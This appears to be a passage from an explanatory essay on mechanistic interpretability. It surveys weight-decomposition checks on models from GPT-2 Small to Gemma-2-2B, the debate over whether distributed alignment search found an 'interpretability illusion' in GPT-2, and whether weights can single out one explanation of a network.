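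Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they retrained the nonzero entries. This is about the same as the loss of a model trained with sparse weights from the start (3.45), but after retraining, the pieces no longer come only from the original matrices. They ran the comparisons with other methods themselves, and they checked the meaning of only six pieces, using labels from a language model. They say verifying the method at larger scales remains an open problem.

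Manvi and Tajreen, also in August 2026, covered more matrices but examined less of each one. They divided the columns of each matrix into blocks, or tiles, and applied SVD to each block. Gemma-2-2B's MLP output matrices, for example, have 9,216 columns. Using blocks of 512 columns and two pieces per block gives 36 pieces per matrix, whereas a full SVD could have up to 2,304.

They measured what share of a layer's output lies along each piece's output direction, compared with a random direction. In layer 12's MLP output matrix, tiling scored 0.122 and the largest pieces of an ordinary SVD scored 0.015. For matrices that write to the residual stream, they also added each output direction to the stream and checked whether the logits changed as predicted from the weights. In the last layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for MLP outputs and 0.75 for attention outputs.

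All 182 matrices passed, seven in each of 26 layers, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Manvi and Tajreen chose the thresholds, and their program tried several settings and kept the best one that passed. The test on logits applied to only two of the seven kinds of matrix and didn't count in the first six layers. In later layers, a correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass it. The value matrices and one kind of MLP matrix passed only after the researchers adjusted them using activations. The pieces also have no labels, so passing shows that they account for some of what the layers write, but not that anyone knows what they do.

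### The largest checks so far

The next table lists some of the largest models for which researchers have reported each kind of check.

| Kind of check | Model | Part examined | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of accuracy, Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer without an MLP | Whole network on one task | 2024 |
| Pieces that add up to the weights, Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | All attention and MLP matrices | April 2026 |
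| Sparse factors, Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 117 million parameters | All attention and MLP matrices, approximately | August 2026 |
| Tiled SVD, Manvi and Tajreen | Gemma-2-2B | A few pieces of every attention and MLP matrix | August 2026 |
| Descriptions of single weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Pythia-70m and smaller-scale sparse models | A sample of MLP weights | July 2026 |
| Sparse factors, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | One MLP matrix | August 2026 |
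| OV tables, Elhelo and Geva | 70 billion parameters | What heads write, for 20 relations | 2024 |
| Transcoder circuits, companion paper to Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public | Single prompts and small groups of related ones | 2025 |

Checks on models with billions of parameters either cover only one behaviour, one matrix or one type of connection, or keep only a few pieces of each matrix. The decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model comes closest to a complete account of a language model's weights, but it leaves out the embeddings and fails its hardest removal tests. Ameisen and colleagues developed their transcoder method mainly on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't compare the resulting circuits with them.

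Fully decomposing a large model could take a lot of compute even if the method worked perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues used a helper network about eight times the size of the model they were explaining. At that ratio, a 27-billion-parameter model would need a helper with more than 200 billion parameters. Nobody has established how large the helper needs to be, so a smaller one might be enough. Targeted decomposition takes much less compute, but a researcher has to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

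## Does agreement with the weights single out one explanation?

Suppose compute were free, and a researcher could compare any explanation with every weight in a network. There is a short argument that only one explanation would pass:

1. The architecture and the weights fix the network's output for every input and for every intervention on its activations.
2. Incompatible explanations disagree about at least one of those outputs.
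3. The weights therefore agree with at most one of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but many explanations that researchers call incompatible predict the same outputs. Checking explanations against the weights can rule out some that pass other tests, but it usually leaves more than one.

### What weights add to experiments

The weights determine every output almost by definition. A network with fixed weights is a deterministic calculation, apart from rounding, and it stays one if a researcher overwrites some of its activations.

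If explanations differ only in the outputs they predict, someone who could run every possible intervention would never need to look at a weight. For example, in the XOR network $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, a researcher can read the −2 from the weights, or find it by running the network on (1, 1), overwriting $h_1$ with its value from (0, 0), and seeing the output change to −2.

Weights are useful because nobody can run every intervention. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and setting each to one of just two values gives $2^{3072}$ combinations, a number with 925 digits. Yet about 2.4 million output weights, plus biases, determine the layer's output for every combination.

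Weights also provide information about cases that a test set leaves out. In the XOR network with an added idle neuron, swapping that neuron's activations between binary inputs only replaces 0 with 0, so its outgoing weight never affects a result. Setting the neuron to 1 would reveal the weight immediately, but a researcher would have to think of that test first.

### Explanations that agree about every output

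The weak point in the argument is its claim that incompatible explanations always disagree about some output. Méloux and colleagues' definition of incompatibility does not require this.

Two explanations may differ only in how much detail they give, as "count" and "OR" do for a neuron in the XOR network. They may also group the parts differently. If a network has two identical neurons, each with half the outgoing weight a single neuron would need, a researcher can describe them as one mechanism stored twice or as two mechanisms. Both descriptions predict the same result for any intervention on either neuron.

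Explanations can also differ in how they label a neuron, although the weights sometimes help to choose between the labels. For example, a neuron could be either a NOR gate or a NAND gate, depending on the cut-off applied to its activation $h$, and a later neuron that receives $h$ may impose a cut-off.

| Inputs that are on | $h$ | $\text{ReLU}(h - 1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(1 - h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 0 |
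| One | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A later neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(h - 1)$ responds only when neither input is on, so it uses $h$ as a NOR gate. One that computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - h)$ distinguishes the case where both inputs are on from all other cases, so it uses $h$ as a NAND gate. A network could also compute XOR as $1 - \text{ReLU}(h-1) - \text{ReLU}(1-h)$, and then neither label would be enough to describe how it uses $h$.

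Explanations that name different locations often conflict less than they seem to. In the network with two parallel pathways, "A does the task" and "B does the task" are both true. They conflict only if each includes the claim that nothing else contributes, in which case the weights can show that both are wrong. The argument therefore works best for explanations that describe what the rest of the network does, and many published circuits come without such a description.

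### A direction that the weights count against

A dispute about GPT-2 gives a real case in which weights count against an explanation that passed a swapping test. The test overwrites only part of a layer's activations, the part that lies along some direction $v$ of length 1. If $h_B$ holds the activations on the current input and $h_A$ those on another, the swap produces

$$h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\, v$$

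*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds $v$ by gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues proposed it in the paper that contains the rotated AND network.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a swap can mislead. The paper describes a toy network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden neurons, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, have activations $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because the weight from $h_1$ to the output and the weight from the input to $h_2$ are both zero.

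We can now swap along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two neurons that do nothing. If the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if this direction stored the input.

The swap works because $h_1$ varies with the input and $h_2$ can affect the output. $h_1$ is in the *null space* of the output weights, so they multiply it by zero. Makelov and colleagues call $h_2$ *dormant* because it could change the output but normally stays constant. The swap copies a difference found only in $h_1$ into $h_2$, which opens a pathway the network doesn't otherwise use.

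They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying a sentence's recipient. To do this task, the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass this information along the residual stream and that the MLP in layer 8 (counting from zero) contributes little. DAS still found a direction in that MLP that seemed to hold the information. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

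| What they swapped | In the layer 8 MLP | In the stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the null-space part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so its null space takes up at least three quarters of the dimensions. Anyone with the matrix can prove that the null-space part has no effect by itself, but removing it destroys most of the swap's effect. No direction in the stream is invisible to everything that comes later, so there Makelov and colleagues had to use the null space of the query matrices of three heads that earlier work had linked to the task. Removing the null-space part in the stream makes little difference, but this weight check depends on already knowing which heads matter.

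These results come from names, places and sentence patterns that DAS hadn't seen in training, so testing on new sentences didn't reveal the problem. It became clear when Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and could find a direction with an even stronger effect. The swap's success is therefore not evidence that training had stored the name's position in that layer.

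### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and argue that the null-space test also rules out good directions. In the toy network, both sides agree that $h_3$ is a faithful direction. But its vector, (0, 0, 1), has a null-space part, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect.

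The good direction keeps only 20% of the effect if its remainder is left shorter than length 1. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the full effect returns. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, because the network has only one output and both remainders lie along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the good one. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which looks like a mistake. But their broader point is right, because neither version of the test picks out the good direction in this network.

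They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The swap in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the swap in the stream. They add that a large percentage change in the logit difference may mean very little, since a model that goes from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence loses half its preference without changing its answer. But GPT-2's preference on this task is much stronger than in that example. The right name starts out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and losing 46.7% of that preference would still leave it between six and seven times as likely. Since several heads contribute to the signal, such a large change from one component is significant even if it rarely flips the answer.

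More seriously, the toy network's hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so one can rotate its coordinates without changing what the network computes. In suitable coordinates, the "illusory" direction carries the input to the output, and the other two directions are disconnected and dormant. Both papers acknowledge this. The weights are therefore evidence against that direction only if the three neurons are the right units for describing the network.

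Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from the MLP with those in the residual stream, although these components seem to do different jobs. They also admit that it is hard to define a "true" mechanistic explanation. The MLP could contain two representations of the name's position that cancel each other. They find this unlikely, partly because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. Their argument also predicts such a direction in every MLP layer between two communicating heads, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. These are good reasons, but they are judgments about plausibility, which can't be read from the weights.

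The two sides disagree more about what counts as an "illusion" than about how GPT-2 works. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, swaps along a direction in the stream after layer 8 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also listed as a co-author of the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. The two sides still disagree about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates is part of the network's causal structure.

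Méloux and colleagues say that being clear about goals resolves the dispute, since the explanations that DAS produces still allow prediction and control. That seems to overrate the MLP direction, because someone who used it to find where GPT-2 stores the name's position would look in the wrong place.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS only looks for linear directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens without this limit. Their researcher can apply any reversible function $\varphi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse of $\varphi$ to get back to activations. They prove that any algorithm can then be matched to any network under five assumptions:

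- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, if every input produces different activations, $\varphi$ can act as a lookup table. It can recover the inputs from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give that answer.

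Some networks don't meet the assumption that different inputs produce different activations, and their weights show why. The XOR network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ has the same hidden activations, 0 and 0, for (0, 0) and (1, 1). OR is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, so no map, however powerful, can find an OR variable in that layer. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, so this limit may not rule out many explanations of language models.

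In their experiments, $\varphi$ was a trained neural network. They tested a simple algorithm for the recipient task that first works out the order of the names and then picks one. The swaps worked perfectly in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In the 410-million-parameter model, which started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps approached that level only as the model got better at the task.

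The powerful maps failed when the test sentences contained new names, which suggests they had partly memorized the training examples. Testing on new names would therefore rule out these maps, although a similar test didn't rule out the direction in GPT-2's MLP. Allowing only linear maps wouldn't have ruled out that direction either, because it is linear. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to prefer linear maps, but say they can't justify this formally and know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a map.

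### Would a weight requirement restrict the maps?

A weight requirement would do little here unless it also applied to the map. Let $f$ be what the weights compute between two layers, with maps $\varphi_1$ before it and $\varphi_2$ after it. In the new coordinates, this step is

$$z \;\mapsto\; \varphi_2\big(f(\varphi_1^{-1}(z))\big)$$

An explanation would agree with the weights if $f$, translated through the maps $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, matched the corresponding step of the algorithm. But a researcher who can choose the maps freely can make very different functions $f$ match the same algorithm. The maps would then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the weights.

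One could allow only the changes of coordinates that the architecture permits, such as reordering and rescaling neurons or rotating the residual stream. This would exclude lookup tables, but also most methods for dealing with superposition, because they describe a layer using more features than it has neurons. A limit on the size of the map would be more flexible, but someone would have to choose the limit.

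Repeating the search on random weights may be the most useful check, since it doesn't require a theory of how networks store information. Researchers have already done this with weight masks. Both the direction in GPT-2's MLP and Sutter and colleagues' most powerful maps fail this check. Passing it wouldn't prove an explanation right, because a search could do better on trained weights than on random ones and still pick the wrong location.

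The most direct way to find out how much the weights narrow the choice of explanation would be to repeat Méloux and colleagues' enumeration and discard every explanation that conflicts with the weights, a step they did not include. This would take little compute, since their main XOR network has only 18 weights and 7 offsets.

The weights would probably narrow down where the algorithm runs more than what it is. Each of the 85 perfect circuits leaves out part of the network. If a circuit is taken to mean that the intact network doesn't need the parts it leaves out, two circuits can both be correct only if nothing outside the parts they share matters. That should eliminate many circuits. The hundreds of interpretations of each circuit would be harder to eliminate, because many of them differ in their cut-offs, and the weights specify a cut-off only where a later neuron imposes one.

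### One mechanism, several, or whatever works

How much the remaining explanations matter depends on what one thinks an explanation is. Realists expect a trained network to have one mechanism for researchers to discover. Méloux and colleagues think that much interpretability research assumes this, and that the assumption appeals partly because people prefer a single coherent story. A realist wants the weights to rule out all but one explanation, and takes the survival of any others as a sign that the tests are too weak.

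The rotated toy network shows that the weights don't determine which units are the real ones, which is a problem for realists. They could instead commit only to what the surviving explanations have in common. For example, "count" and "OR" both imply that the neuron's activation is higher when an input is on than when neither is. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

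Pluralists accept several explanations and want to use the weights to rule out false ones. Wu and colleagues lean this way, writing that sufficiently complex models probably have several distinct and fully correct abstractions. Pluralists usually argue that explanations can coexist because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. But Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed, so this argument doesn't apply to their XOR results. A pluralist would have to say that those explanations are different labels for the same thing, or that the network runs several algorithms side by side.

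For pragmatists, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They would read the weights only when this works better than running experiments. Changing a fact in a language model by editing one weight matrix shows both the appeal and the limits of this view. The edit often works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to the edit being nearly equivalent, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, to an intervention along a single direction that depends heavily on the null space. If the aim is only to change one answer, it doesn't matter where the fact was stored.

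Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which editing one fact in a model often failed to update other facts that logically depend on it. So an explanation can be good enough to change one answer and still be a poor guide to what else will change. Pragmatists who care about untested inputs have practical reasons to want an explanation that agrees with the weights, even if they don't believe there is only one.
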